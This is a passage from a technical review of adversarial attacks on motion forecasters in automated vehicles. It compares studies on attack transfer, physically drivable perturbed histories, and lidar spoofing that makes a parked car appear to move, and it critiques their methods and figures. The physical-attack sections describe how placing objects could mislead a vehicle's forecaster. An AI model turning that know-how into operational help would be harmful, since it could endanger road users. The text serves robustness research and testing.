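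The search itself does not limit speed, acceleration or curvature. Li and colleagues argue that such limits trap other searches in poor solutions, and that a history close to the original will be realistic anyway. The second claim doesn't follow, because small shifts can imply large accelerations. If three successive positions half a second apart are shifted 0.3 m left, 0.3 m right and 0.3 m left, the sideways acceleration at the middle one changes by 4.8 m/s². Zhang's group allowed at most 1.9 m/s² on Apolloscape. The dynamics check removes impossible motions from the success rates, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the averages for the error attacks.

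Li's group give every method a budget of 1,000 queries per scene, yet their worked example takes 2,007. The size of the change in that example falls from 9.48 m to 1.20 m after 24 queries and to 0.29 m at the end. The budget may really be 1,000 rounds, since each round needs at least one query for the sideways step and one for the step towards the original. Most of the improvement comes within the first 300 queries, so the extra ones probably make little difference to the result. However, they matter for the claim that the method beats particle swarm, which would then have had half as many queries. Li's group also limited the swarm to the range of changes their own method had found, which may have put it at a further disadvantage.

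Li and colleagues present yes-or-no access as more realistic than access to scores. But in their experiments, the yes or no comes from comparing the full forecast with the true future, so anyone who can run this attack can also compute a score. An outsider who can't see the forecast might get a yes-or-no answer by watching whether the ego vehicle brakes, but would have to repeat the manoeuvre hundreds of times in the same traffic.

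### Reusing histories from another model

Histories that mislead a substitute forecaster may also mislead the real target, which is called transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, and 90.25% of the transferred histories raised the error above its clean level. This figure counts increases of any size. To measure the strength of transfer, they divided the error on the target model by the error on the source model (the one used in the search) and averaged this ratio over their six attack goals.

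By this score, attacks transferred most easily to FQA, at 61% from GRIP++ and 65% from Trajectron++. Transfer to GRIP++ reached 40% to 43%, and transfer to Trajectron++ only about 16%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that attacks transfer less well to Trajectron++ because it uses more motion features, which a search on a simpler model does not exploit.

The score overstates transfer when transfer is weak, because forecasters make errors even on unaltered histories. A rough calculation from the same study's average errors suggests that a history with no adversarial effect would score 6% to 8% on Trajectron++, so ordinary error may account for nearly half of that model's 16% score.

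Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the percentage rise in error on the target model by the percentage rise on the source model, averaged over ADE, FDE, miss rate and off-road rate. Transfer rates were at least 77% between models with the same backbone, but these models were the same network with and without its map. Adversarial histories also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++.

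The two measures can differ a lot on the same data. Cao's strongest attack raised the ADE of AgentFormer with a map from 1.83 m to 3.39 m (85%). Suppose the same histories raise the ADE of the version without a map from 2.20 m to 3.64 m (65%). Computed from ADE alone, the transfer would be 77% by Cao's definition and 107% by Zhang's. If the histories had no effect on that version, the figures would be 0% and 65%.

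### Transfer and training data in the *STEP* experiments

Schumann and colleagues compared four forecasters on the roundabouts of rounD, training each on the much larger Argoverse 2 alone, on Argoverse 2 followed by brief fine-tuning on rounD, and on rounD alone. They built attacks only against the rounD-only versions of ADAPT, AutoBot and Wayformer, so every other result measures transfer. The table gives the best-of-six ADE in metres, with attacks allowed to move past positions by up to 1 m.

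| Forecaster | Training data | Clean | Attack built on ADAPT | Attack built on AutoBot | Attack built on Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Argoverse 2 | 3.06 | 3.61 | 3.19 | 3.23 |
| ADAPT | both | 1.82 | 2.36 | 1.89 | 1.88 |
| ADAPT | rounD | 1.74 | 2.32 | 1.79 | 1.83 |
| FJMP | Argoverse 2 | 5.81 | 6.88 | 6.54 | 6.54 |
| FJMP | both | 2.61 | 12.03 | 12.06 | 12.05 |
| FJMP | rounD | 2.02 | 12.52 | 12.57 | 12.66 |
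| AutoBot | Argoverse 2 | 5.00 | 9.45 | 9.30 | 9.30 |
| AutoBot | both | 1.88 | 12.29 | 12.28 | 12.28 |
| AutoBot | rounD | 1.65 | 14.49 | 14.49 | 14.49 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 3.21 | 8.53 | 8.26 | 8.33 |
| Wayformer | both | 1.27 | 9.61 | 9.40 | 9.64 |
| Wayformer | rounD | 1.36 | 10.31 | 10.16 | 10.23 |

ADAPT was by far the most robust. An attack aimed at ADAPT raised its error by 34%, while AutoBot's error grew almost ninefold and Wayformer's more than sevenfold. Histories built against other models hardly affected ADAPT, and some with tighter limits made its forecasts slightly more accurate. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the smoothing in their attack may help ADAPT.

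For the other three forecasters, it made almost no difference which model the attack targeted. Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker may need access only to a model trained on similar data, not to the one in the vehicle. But the cause may instead be the smoothing that all the altered histories share, as Wayformer's near-constant error suggested. The published comparison does not include smoothing without an attack, which would help to separate the two explanations. If smoothing is the cause, the result is weaker evidence about attackers but more worrying for ordinary driving, where tracking software may also smooth its output.

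Training on Argoverse 2 alone gave these three forecasters the highest clean errors but the lowest errors under attack. Schumann and colleagues think the size and variety of the dataset may explain the robustness. Fine-tuning on rounD removed much of this robustness. For FJMP, it cut the clean error from 5.81 m to 2.61 m but raised the error under attack from under 7 m to 12 m. None of the attacks was built against the Argoverse 2 versions, though, so their worst-case errors could be higher.

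### Attacks through a learned latent space

*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate search for each scene with a neural network that generates adversarial histories. The network is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a history into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into a history. Changing the vector alters the motion as a whole, whereas PGD shifts individual positions.

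The latent vector has one number for the time gap at which the vehicle passes a given point, three for the intention to go straight, left or right, and others for everything else. The attack adds random noise to the time gap and the unlabelled numbers, scaled by the attacker's speed and distance from the ego vehicle, and cuts off extreme values. It changes the intention numbers so that the attacker seems more likely to head for the ego vehicle's lane. During training, a second network pushes the latent vectors towards set statistical distributions, which should keep the decoded motion plausible. The training loss also pulls the forecast towards a point on the lane ahead of the ego vehicle.

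Bai's group trained the attack on Argoverse against VectorNet, a graph-based forecaster from 2020. The trained network can attack other models without access to their gradients. However, its inputs include the true futures of both the attacker and the ego vehicle, which a driver would have to guess.

In 250 tests per setting, the attack succeeded 89.2% of the time on VectorNet and 87.6% on TNT, which first predicts likely destinations and then the paths to them. SA-Attack, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 85.2% and 72.4% on the same two models. The attack succeeded only 41.6% of the time on Traj-LLM, a forecaster built on a pre-trained language model, although it raised the model's ADE from 1.88 m to 3.11 m. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that Traj-LLM is more robust, but the attack may instead transfer poorly from VectorNet to such a different model.

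Some of the baseline figures are doubtful. Three of the four ADE and FDE pairs that Bai's group list for the two versions of Zhang's search match, to the centimetre, figures that Cao and colleagues had published for AgentFormer and Trajectron++ on nuScenes. Those are different models and a different dataset, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. SA-Attack is therefore the more useful comparison. Bai's group also tried their own attack on a real car in traffic that included simulated attackers.

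### Which forecasters researchers have tested

Most published attacks target models from 2019 to 2021. The *STEP* experiments extend to designs from 2022 and 2023, and Traj-LLM dates from 2024. Li's group still used GRIP++ and Trajectron++ in 2026.

Newer forecasters are compared with other models, such as the transformer-based QCNet (2023) and MTR. *CDKFormer* (2025) compares its clean accuracy with both, and *COTTA* (2026), a study of how to adapt forecasters to Korean roads, describes QCNet as a milestone. There seem to be no published attack tests on QCNet, MTR, or any model released in 2025 or 2026 that forecasts the motion of other road users, though some may exist.

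In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran white-box attacks on new models in a test car, but these models predict the car's own path. PGD raised their final errors from under 0.08 m to as much as 8 m. The attack could change any of the 97 input numbers, including the flags that mark whether a nearby road user exists, so no driver could reproduce it.

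The older results are a poor guide to how newer forecasters would perform under attack. ADAPT and Wayformer appeared within about a year of each other, yet the same attack method raised one's error by a third and the other's more than sevenfold. Trajectron++ forecasts control inputs, unlike many later models. The finding that attackers hardly need gradients comes from tests with histories of six positions, while newer models often use 50.

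## Keeping the perturbed motion drivable

A driver can mislead a forecaster only with a history that a car can drive. Someone who falsifies the sensor data has more freedom, but Schumann and colleagues point out that simple filters on acceleration and steering would catch physically impossible motion. A tester who ignores vehicle dynamics may therefore report failures that could never occur on a road.

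### How a shift of 10 cm becomes an impossible manoeuvre

A history is a list of positions, so a tester has to calculate the acceleration from the differences between them. For three successive positions recorded $\Delta t$ apart, the acceleration at the middle one is

$$a^t = \frac{p^{t+1} - 2p^t + p^{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

Moving $p^t$ by a distance $d$ and leaving its neighbours in place changes the acceleration at step $t$ by $2d/\Delta t^2$ and the acceleration at each neighbouring step by $d/\Delta t^2$ in the opposite direction. For a shift of 10 cm, the change at the middle step is 20 m/s² at 10 Hz but only 0.8 m/s² at 2 Hz. Cao and colleagues put the limit of a top sports car at about 10 m/s². The shift is therefore impossible to drive at 10 Hz but looks like light braking at 2 Hz.

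A low sampling rate makes it harder to check whether the motion is drivable. The formula gives a weighted average of the true acceleration over the two intervals around step $t$, which together last one second at 2 Hz. If a car swerved at 8 m/s² for a quarter of a second and did not otherwise accelerate, the computed value would be at most 3.5 m/s². The motion is impossible if the computed value exceeds the car's limit, but a value below the limit is only weak evidence that the car could drive it.

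### Limits taken from recorded traffic

Zhang and colleagues based their limits on the trajectories in each test set. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of five quantities: speed, forward and sideways acceleration, and the rates at which the two accelerations change. Each quantity in an altered history could be up to three standard deviations from its mean. If the quantities are normally distributed, this range covers 99.7% of the recorded values (Zhang and colleagues say 99.9%). The 1 m cap on the displacement of each position also applied.

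| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Forward acceleration (m/s²) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Change in forward acceleration (m/s³) | Change in sideways acceleration (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 21.1 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| NGSIM | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| nuScenes | 17.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

These limits depend on the recordings, not on what a car can do. The forward limit on Apolloscape is almost seven times the limit on NGSIM, although the same car could drive in both places. Part of the difference is that highway traffic is calmer than city traffic, but tracking errors probably contribute too. Cao and colleagues found nuScenes accelerations above 20 m/s², which no road car can reach. Still, the limit that Zhang's group derived for nuScenes is only 2.6 m/s², so a cutoff of three standard deviations excluded the worst of these errors.

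The limits work less well for steering. A car that follows a curve of radius $r$ at speed $v$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. At 1 m/s, the nuScenes limit of 0.9 m/s² on sideways acceleration allows a turning radius of 1.1 m, but most cars need about 5 m. A slow car can therefore almost turn on the spot without breaking any of the five limits.

This probably explains why Cao's group found that 9% to 14% of histories on nuScenes, depending on the forecaster, broke the curvature limit. One turned almost 90 degrees within a short distance. Elsewhere in the same paper, Cao's group report 11% to 19% for the same forecasters and do not explain the difference. They then corrected the method by taking the limits from real vehicles and limiting curvature directly. Curvature is almost proportional to the angle of the steering wheel, so limiting it effectively limits steering.

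### Changing the controls instead of the positions

In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues search over what a driver controls. The search alters the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ at each step, and a kinematic bicycle model turns them into positions. This model treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel, which roll without slipping. With position $p$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$, one step is

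$$
\begin{aligned}
p^{t+1} &= p^t + v^t\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta^t,\ \sin\theta^t) \\
\theta^{t+1} &= \theta^t + \kappa^t v^t\,\Delta t \\
v^{t+1} &= v^t + a^t\,\Delta t
\end{aligned}
$$

The model also works in reverse. The distance between two successive positions gives the speed, and the direction of the line between them gives the heading. The controls follow from these:

$$a^t = \frac{v^{t+1}-v^t}{\Delta t}, \qquad \kappa^t = \frac{\theta^{t+1}-\theta^t}{v^t\,\Delta t}$$

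Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, and the search raises the curvature by 0.05 m⁻¹ for a single step of 0.1 s. The heading turns by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, and each later step moves the car another 5 cm sideways. One second after the change, the car is 45 cm from its original path. The shift builds up gradually, whereas a search over positions can move one point without moving its neighbours.

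The method has two stages:

1. Reconstruct a dense path. The nuScenes positions are half a second apart, too sparse for reliable estimates of acceleration and curvature. Cao's group fill the gaps with straight lines, convert the result into controls, and adjust the controls with five steps of Adam. The loss rewards a path that passes close to the recorded positions and penalises controls outside a car's normal range.
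2. Attack the forecaster. Starting from these controls, 30 rounds of PGD change the acceleration and curvature within fixed limits. The model converts the controls into a path, and the forecaster receives the positions on that path.

The loss in the second stage has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\mathrm{ADE} + 0.3\,l_{\mathrm{col}} + 0.1\,l_{\mathrm{bh}} + \gamma\,l_{\mathrm{dyn}}$$

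The term $l_{\mathrm{col}}$ grows as the attacker gets closer to other road users, $l_{\mathrm{bh}}$ grows with the distance from the original history, and $l_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ penalises values of speed, heading, acceleration and curvature that fall outside their ranges.

This method sets hard limits on the controls but not on the distance from the original path. The penalty for a distance of $x$ metres is $l_{\mathrm{bh}} = x - 1/(1+e^{-x}) + 0.5$. After weighting, it is 0.08 at 1 m and 0.16 at 2 m, while every extra metre of ADE lowers the loss by 1. The search can therefore move the car well over 1 m if that makes the forecast sufficiently worse. In the 2024 master's thesis that preceded the L-GAP study, Jeroen Hagenus also objects that a penalty of this kind sets no absolute limit on the deviation.

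### How much error remained under the stricter limits

Cao's group tested two versions of their attack. One keeps the car's state at the start of the history and lets everything after it change, including the car's present position. The other keeps the present state as recorded and changes only the motion leading up to it. The table gives the ADE in metres on the 150 nuScenes validation scenes.

| Forecaster | Clean | Zhang's attack | Share of its histories that break the curvature limit | Zhang's attack, corrected limits | AdvDO, present state fixed | AdvDO, starting state fixed |
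|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 10% | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 9% | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 12% | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 14% | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

The corrected limits removed almost all of the effect of Zhang's attack, although only about one history in ten had broken the curvature limit. If those histories alone had caused the difference, each would have had to add about 4.6 m to the error of AgentFormer with its map. More likely, the new limits also weakened attacks that had stayed within the curvature limit, because Zhang's method scales down the whole change whenever it breaks a limit. Cao's group also ran the method for only 30 rounds, while Zhang's group had allowed up to 100.

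With the starting state fixed, AdvDO raised ADE by 70% to 85%. For AgentFormer with a map, FDE rose from 3.81 m to 5.75 m, the miss rate from 28.2% to 44.0%, and the off-road rate from 4.7% to 10.4%. None of these histories broke the curvature limit, because the method prevents it.

However, when the present state was fixed, ADE rose by only 15% to 32%. Cao's group conclude that the present state plays an important part in forecasts. On roads with little curvature, the attack with a fixed present state even did better than the one that could change it. The smaller increases are probably a fairer measure of the forecaster's weakness, because the recorded future still starts from where the car is. When the attack can change the present state, the car may have a different position, speed and heading, but the tester still scores the forecast against the recorded future.

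A motion can be physically possible and still look odd. Cao's group showed five licensed drivers 50 altered histories, drawn on a map with lanes and crossings, and asked whether they broke traffic rules. On average, a driver objected to 2.2 of them (4.4%). The study was small and had no unaltered histories for comparison. Because the question was about traffic rules, the answers are evidence that the cars mostly kept to their lanes, but little evidence that the steering or braking was plausible.

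Cao's group also measured how closely the perturbed histories matched the originals, and AdvDO's were closer than those from Zhang's attack on all five measures. One of these is the Fréchet distance, which compares whole paths. It was 0.25 for Zhang's attack, 0.14 for AdvDO with the starting state fixed and 0.06 with the present state fixed. The strongest attack therefore changed the history less than Zhang's weaker one, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect.

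A fixed limit on curvature fails at high speeds. At 15 m/s, a curvature of 0.05 m⁻¹ requires a sideways acceleration of 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can hold. The bicycle model allows this motion because it assumes the wheels never slip. A tester therefore needs to limit curvature for slow cars and sideways acceleration for fast ones.

### Rebuilding the history by following a path

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) first searches for the most harmful history and then makes it drivable. The search starts from 20 random changes and runs for up to 50 rounds, and the only limit on the changes is a cap of 1 m on each displacement. The method then adds a real state at each end of the history. The one at the start is normally the recorded position just before the history, and the one at the end is always the first position of the recorded future. The resulting reference path may be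 impossible for a car to drive.

A simulated car then follows this path by pure pursuit, a standard steering method in which the car always aims at a point a set distance ahead. The distance $p_v$ is twice the average speed. If the point lies $\vartheta$ metres to the side of the car's current direction, the car needs a curvature of

$$\kappa = \frac{2\vartheta}{p_v^2}$$

At 5 m/s the car aims 10 m ahead. If the target point is 0.5 m to the left, the required curvature is 0.01 m⁻¹, a gentle curve with a radius of 100 m. A vehicle model limits how quickly the curvature can change, and the car re-aims every 20 cm. It steers back toward its real state at the far end, so the path joins the recorded future smoothly. Yin's group then sample points at equal intervals along the finished path and use them as the adversarial history.

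ADE rose from 2.57 m to 5.66 m on average over five pairings of model and dataset, while acceleration stayed at or below 1.8 m/s² in every scene. When Yin and colleagues ran Zhang's method for comparison, about 10% of its histories exceeded 6 m/s², which they take as the usual maximum for an ordinary car. Zhang's own limits allow this on Apolloscape, where the forward limit is 9.9 m/s², but not on nuScenes.

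The low accelerations may partly be a side effect of the reconstruction. The simulated car uses the average speed of the scene, and points at equal distances along the path describe a car that never speeds up or slows down. If the real car brakes from 10 m/s to 5 m/s over two seconds, the rebuilt history would show it travelling at a steady 7.5 m/s, up to 1.25 m behind its real position. Its speed would then drop abruptly to 5 m/s where the recorded future begins, even though the path is smooth. The forecaster would also lose its only sign that the car was braking, so some of the error may come from missing information rather than from the chosen shape of the path.

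### Penalising curvature

*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024), by Yingkai Dong and colleagues, addresses the problem that a history can satisfy every physical limit and still be so unlike human driving that an anomaly detector flags it. Dong's group turn the constraints into penalties with adjustable weights (Lagrangian relaxation) and define the attack's goal in Frenet coordinates, which measure distance along a reference path and sideways distance from it. According to Schumann and colleagues, the attack penalises both the curvature of the altered path and the rate at which the curvature changes, so it favours gentle, steady steering.

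Dong's group report success rates above 87% on two forecasters and two datasets, higher than any other attack they compared. They also found that the attack tolerated noise from the perception system. A success rate depends on how large an error counts as success, so these figures are not directly comparable with the errors in metres above. Like other penalty methods, this one can keep average curvature low and still allow one sharp turn, so a tester has to check each finished history against hard limits.

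Checking the dynamics only after the search, as *DTP-Attack* does, wastes queries on impossible histories. It also can't show whether a slightly different history would have been both harmful and drivable.

### Why the recorded future must stay reachable

All these methods score the forecast against the car's recorded future. But the altered history leaves the car in a different state, from which it may be unable to drive that future. Yin's group noticed that AdvDO's histories drift from the originals and no longer join the recorded future properly. Schumann and colleagues argue that this mismatch can make the measured error meaningless.

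Their example is a car that means to turn left across the path of an automated vehicle. The attacker changes the car's approach so that the forecaster predicts it will go straight on. If the altered approach leaves the car unable to make the turn, it will go straight on and the forecast will be correct. The forecast still counts as a large error when compared with the recorded left turn.

The effect can be large even for small changes. Suppose a car drives at 5 m/s and the search adds 1.3 m/s² of acceleration throughout a 1.1 s history. The car ends up 1.4 m/s faster and about 0.8 m further ahead. The recorded position a tenth of a second later is still 0.3 m behind the altered car's last position, so the altered car would have to jump backwards to join the recording. If the forecaster makes the reasonable prediction that the car will keep its new speed, its ADE against the recording over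 the next 1.2 s is about 1.7 m.

To avoid this, Schumann and colleagues alter the future as well as the past, changing acceleration and curvature over the whole period while keeping the altered future close to the recorded path. The attacker then always has a drivable way to complete the original manoeuvre. Altering the future also lets them search for real collisions that the forecaster fails to predict.

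The changes have to respect several limits:

- The search may change the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature by at most 0.05 m⁻¹ at any step.
- The resulting curvature can't exceed 0.2 m⁻¹, which is a turning radius of 5 m. The resulting acceleration has to lie within the range found in the dataset.
- No past position may move more than 0.9 m, so that the car stays in its lane. Future positions may move freely along the recorded path but no more than 0.9 m to its side.

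A logarithmic barrier enforces the distance limits. The search adds $-\ln(0.9 - d)$ to its loss, averaged over all positions, where $d$ is the distance in metres that a position has moved. This term is 0.1 when the position hasn't moved and 2.3 at 0.8 m, and it goes to infinity as $d$ approaches 0.9 m. If a step would cross the limit, the search halves it until it no longer does. A larger forecast error can outweigh the penalty in AdvDO, but not this barrier.

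Schumann's group also added a variable for the direction of travel. Without it, a car that starts to reverse would appear to have turned 180 degrees in one time step, and the inverse model would return an unrealistically high curvature.

### The results on left turns

Schumann and colleagues compared the methods on 1,024 left turns from L-GAP, with Trajectron++ as the forecaster. The table shows the attacks designed to raise ADE, with each past position kept within 0.9 m of its recorded position. Acceleration and curvature are averages over the altered histories.

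| What limited the attack | ADE (m) | Largest shift (m) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Curvature (m⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.115 | – | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Distance only | 4.045 | 0.77 | 53.4 | 20.9 |
| Distance and dataset statistics (Zhang's method) | 3.073 | 0.71 | 49.4 | 20.1 |
| Distance and controls | 1.030 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 0.006 |
| Distance and controls, with the future also constrained | 0.250 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

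An average acceleration of 53 m/s² is more than five times that of gravity. The positions moved by 0.2 m on average, and in the finite-difference formula, shifting a single position by that much at 10 Hz changes the acceleration by 40 m/s². The curvature corresponds to a turning radius of about 5 cm, though this is partly an artefact of its formula, which divides by the distance travelled and so returns huge values for an almost stationary car. The accelerations alone rule these histories out as drivable.

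Zhang's statistical limits hardly helped on L-GAP, but the dataset is unfavourable for them because some of its drives end in a collision, with accelerations and curvatures far outside normal driving. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that these drives loosen any limit taken from the data, including the acceleration range in their own method. The statistical limits would probably be stricter on calmer traffic, judging by the values for NGSIM.

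Control limits cut the error from 4.045 m to 1.030 m, still nine times the clean error. The constraint on the future then removed 85% of the remaining increase. Some of this reduction came from eliminating cases where the car could no longer follow the recorded path. But the attack was also weaker, because the search made much smaller changes, with a largest shift of 0.15 m against a limit of 0.9 m.

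When Schumann's group kept the same constraints but had the search raise FDE instead, ADE reached 0.581 m, compared with the earlier 0.250 m, and the largest shift was 0.46 m. Drivable attacks that preserve the manoeuvre can therefore raise this forecaster's error to at least five times its normal size, though it remains far below the 4 m that unrestricted shifts produce.

The score still has a small flaw. The constraint on the future lets the car run ahead of or behind the recording, as long as it stays near the recorded path. But Schumann and colleagues measure the error against the recorded positions, not the altered ones, so a forecast that correctly follows a slightly faster car would score worse.

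It is also unclear how far these results generalise, because they come from one forecaster and one kind of manoeuvre in a simulator, with forecasts of only 1.2 s. A forecast that is consistently 0.5 m/s too fast is off by 0.6 m after 1.2 s but by 3 m after six seconds, the usual horizon on nuScenes. The small errors on L-GAP may therefore grow much larger over the horizons that matter to a planner. Schumann's group suggest repeating the tests on more varied data such as nuScenes, and with longer histories and forecasts.

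### What a tester should report

A forecast error under attack is hard to interpret without a description of the motion that caused it. Five measurements cover the problems above:

- The largest displacement of any past position, together with the average. A large value near the limit suggests that the limit, and not the forecaster, determined the result.
- The highest forward and sideways acceleration in each history. An average over all histories can hide a few impossible ones. For data at 2 Hz, the tester should calculate these values on a reconstructed dense path.
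- The highest curvature in each history, leaving out moments when the car is almost stationary.
- The share of histories that break a real vehicle's limits, both before and after the attack. Recorded tracks contain errors of their own, so the share may not be zero even for clean data.
- The share of scenes in which the car can still complete the recorded manoeuvre from its altered state. A simple alternative is to run the attack a second time with the present state fixed and report both errors.

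## Producing the false history on a real road

Nearly every attack described so far alters recorded positions in a file and passes the result straight to the forecaster. On a road, something physical has to produce those positions, and the ego vehicle's sensors and software have to measure them. Among attacks on forecasts of other road users, only two groups seem to have used a real vehicle, and neither had a real car drive an adversarial history. Bai and colleagues used a simulated attacker, and *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a parked car. The rest of the evidence comes from replayed recordings and simulators.

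### From the planned path to the tracked one

A driver must follow the computed path closely to mislead a forecaster. Schumann and colleagues' drivable histories differ from the recorded ones by only tens of centimetres, so straying 10 cm from the path could erase much of the difference. The timing must be just as precise, because a car running 50 ms late at 10 m/s is half a metre behind its planned position.

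The attacker also doesn't know when the ego vehicle will measure the car's position. At 2 Hz, the history contains one position every half second, so a quick swerve between two measurements may barely show. Zhang's test with forecast traffic showed that the motion of other road users matters much less.

The ego vehicle's software then adds its own errors. Zhang and colleagues do not report the tracker's usual error, so it is hard to say how many of their shifts would be distinguishable from it. The closest substitute is the noise Tan's group added to finished histories, at most 10 cm for a car at 10 m/s.

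A tracker has to smooth its positions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each measured position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 cm along each axis. The acceleration computed from three successive positions then has an error of about 12 m/s² at 10 Hz, which is harder than a car can brake, but only 0.5 m/s² at 2 Hz. If the tracker averages each run of three successive positions, a 30 cm shift of a single position becomes a 10 cm shift of three. A drift that builds up steadily over a second passes through almost unchanged. Such smoothing would therefore weaken the zigzags that a search over positions often finds, but would barely affect a slow, drivable change of path.

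### Driving the motion

Zhang and colleagues went beyond data files and reproduced a false lane change in a simulator against Baidu Apollo 6.0, whose forecaster takes two seconds of history at 10 Hz. The Apollo car braked, but an attacker in a simulator can follow its path exactly.

Bai's group used a platform that combines a real test vehicle with simulated traffic. The vehicle ran the Autoware driving software with TNT as its forecaster. The group tried four road layouts:

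- On a straight road, the forecast looked like a U-turn, and the vehicle made an emergency stop.
- On a curve, the wrong forecasts led the vehicle to break a traffic rule and get stuck.
- At an intersection, the vehicle misjudged the cars around it.
- At a T-junction, the forecaster predicted lane changes that never happened, which left the vehicle less room to drive.

Bai's group describe these outcomes in words only and do not report how many runs they made, how often the attack failed, or how the vehicle behaved in the same scenes when the attacker drove normally. The trials suggest that a false forecast can stop a vehicle that runs a complete driving system, but they do not show how often this would happen.

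Bai and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers to the real world, but their trials don't fully support this. The attacker's car was simulated, so it made no steering errors and reflected no laser pulses. The trials therefore left out the attacker's execution error and probably most of the detection error.

Bai's group also has thin evidence that a real car could drive such a history. They compared one altered history with 1,000 recorded ones using dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between paths while allowing for differences in timing. Only one recording (0.1%) fell into the closest band. They take this as a sign of realism, but a single match is weak support, and a history can resemble a recording without being drivable.

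A track test would be more informative. Software would drive the attacking car, and the testers would compare the car's planned path, the path it actually drove and the path the ego vehicle tracked. They would then count wrong forecasts with and without the altered motion. No test of this kind seems to have been published.

### Making a parked car appear to move

Lou and colleagues avoid the driving problem by attacking perception. A lidar detector draws a box around each object it finds, and the box's centre and heading become the object's position and heading in the track. Ordinary objects placed near a parked car add laser returns that distort the car's apparent shape, so the box shifts or turns. If the shift looks like movement, the forecaster may predict that the parked car will pull out.

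The attacker doesn't have to drive precisely or guess what other road users will do, but needs to know the victim's detector, tracker and forecaster. The attacker must also first drive past the parked car, collecting data with a lidar similar to the victim's.

Lou's group measured how far the box can move by simulating 500 placements of objects in each of 100 nuScenes scenes and in one scene they recorded themselves. The centre mostly moved by less than 1 m along each axis, while the heading sometimes reversed completely. If a parked car's positions are sampled at 2 Hz, a jump of 1 m between the last two implies a speed of 2 m/s. A forecaster that extends this speed for three seconds puts the car 6 m away, which is enough to cross the next lane.

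Altering the newest position in the history has the largest effect on the forecast. Lou and colleagues altered one of five past positions at a time, aiming to bring the parked car's forecast as close as possible to the ego vehicle's planned path. Without an attack, the forecast was on average 6.3 m from the planned path. For AgentFormer, altering the oldest position reduced this distance to 5.9 m, while altering the newest reduced it to 3.9 m. For Trajectron++, altering the newest position reduced it to 2.7 m.

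Lou's group offer a reason why each model is sensitive to errors in the current position. Trajectron++ reads the history in order and relies mostly on the last entry, while AgentFormer measures all positions relative to the current one, so an error in that position changes the whole history. This agrees with Cao's finding that attacks on both models lose much of their strength when they cannot alter the recorded current state.

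The attack therefore concentrates on a single place on the road, the attack point, and works backwards in two stages. The first stage searches for the false position and heading that would bring the forecast closest to the ego vehicle's path when the vehicle reaches this point. The second looks for an arrangement of objects that makes the detector return roughly these values. The lidar's view from the attack point depends on the ego vehicle's position, not its speed, so only the older positions change with speed. The first stage averages over a range of speeds to allow for this.

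In the replayed nuScenes scenes, Lou's group inserted simulated laser returns into the recorded scans. The forecast for the parked car entered the ego vehicle's planned path in up to 63% of cases. They call this percentage the collision rate, although it counts predicted conflicts, not crashes. When they designed the attack on Trajectron++ and tested it on AgentFormer, the rate was at most 31%.

The attack was also tested on a real road, where a test car with a roof-mounted lidar drove past a parked Tesla at 5 or 10 km/h. A run counted as a success if the attack changed the car's planned path by more than 1 m on average. For the attack and the random placements, the first two columns show results with the Tesla on the left and on the right. The other tests had the Tesla only on the left.

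| Test | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, 5 km/h | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Attack, 10 km/h | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Objects at random places | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Best of many sampled placements, 5 km/h | 3 of 5 | – |
| Best of many sampled placements, 10 km/h | 3 of 5 | – |
| Attack with objects 10 cm out of place | 3 of 5 | – |
| Attack with objects 30 cm out of place | 1 of 5 | – |
| Attack with the test car's path 1 m further left | 2 of 5 | – |
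| Attack with the test car's path 1 m further right | 3 of 5 | – |

The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and random placement in none of 10, a gap too wide to be chance. Its advantage over the sampled placements is less certain. On the left side, the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 runs and the sampled placements in 6 of 10.

These tests used real lidar scans of real objects, but Lou's group ran the driving software afterwards on data the car had recorded while driving past. No vehicle braked because of the attack. The same car had also collected the data that the attacker used for planning, whereas a real attacker would probably have a different lidar mounted at a different height.

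The low speeds may also have helped. The lidar scans ten times a second, so at 10 km/h the car moves 28 cm between scans, and the closest scan is at most 14 cm from the attack point. At 50 km/h, the closest scan could be 70 cm away. The results with the car's path shifted by 1 m suggest that the attack would still work some of the time at that distance, but those runs were at 5 km/h.

### Spreading the deception over several scans

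A false position in one scan misleads the forecaster only briefly. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a car braking at the attack point may drive on normally a moment later, because the false position is by then one of the older entries in the history.

Yu, Han and colleagues add in their 2025 conference paper, *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, that driving software can easily filter out a single false position and that the ego vehicle may never reach the exact attack point. Their attack still uses objects near a parked car but falsifies five successive positions.

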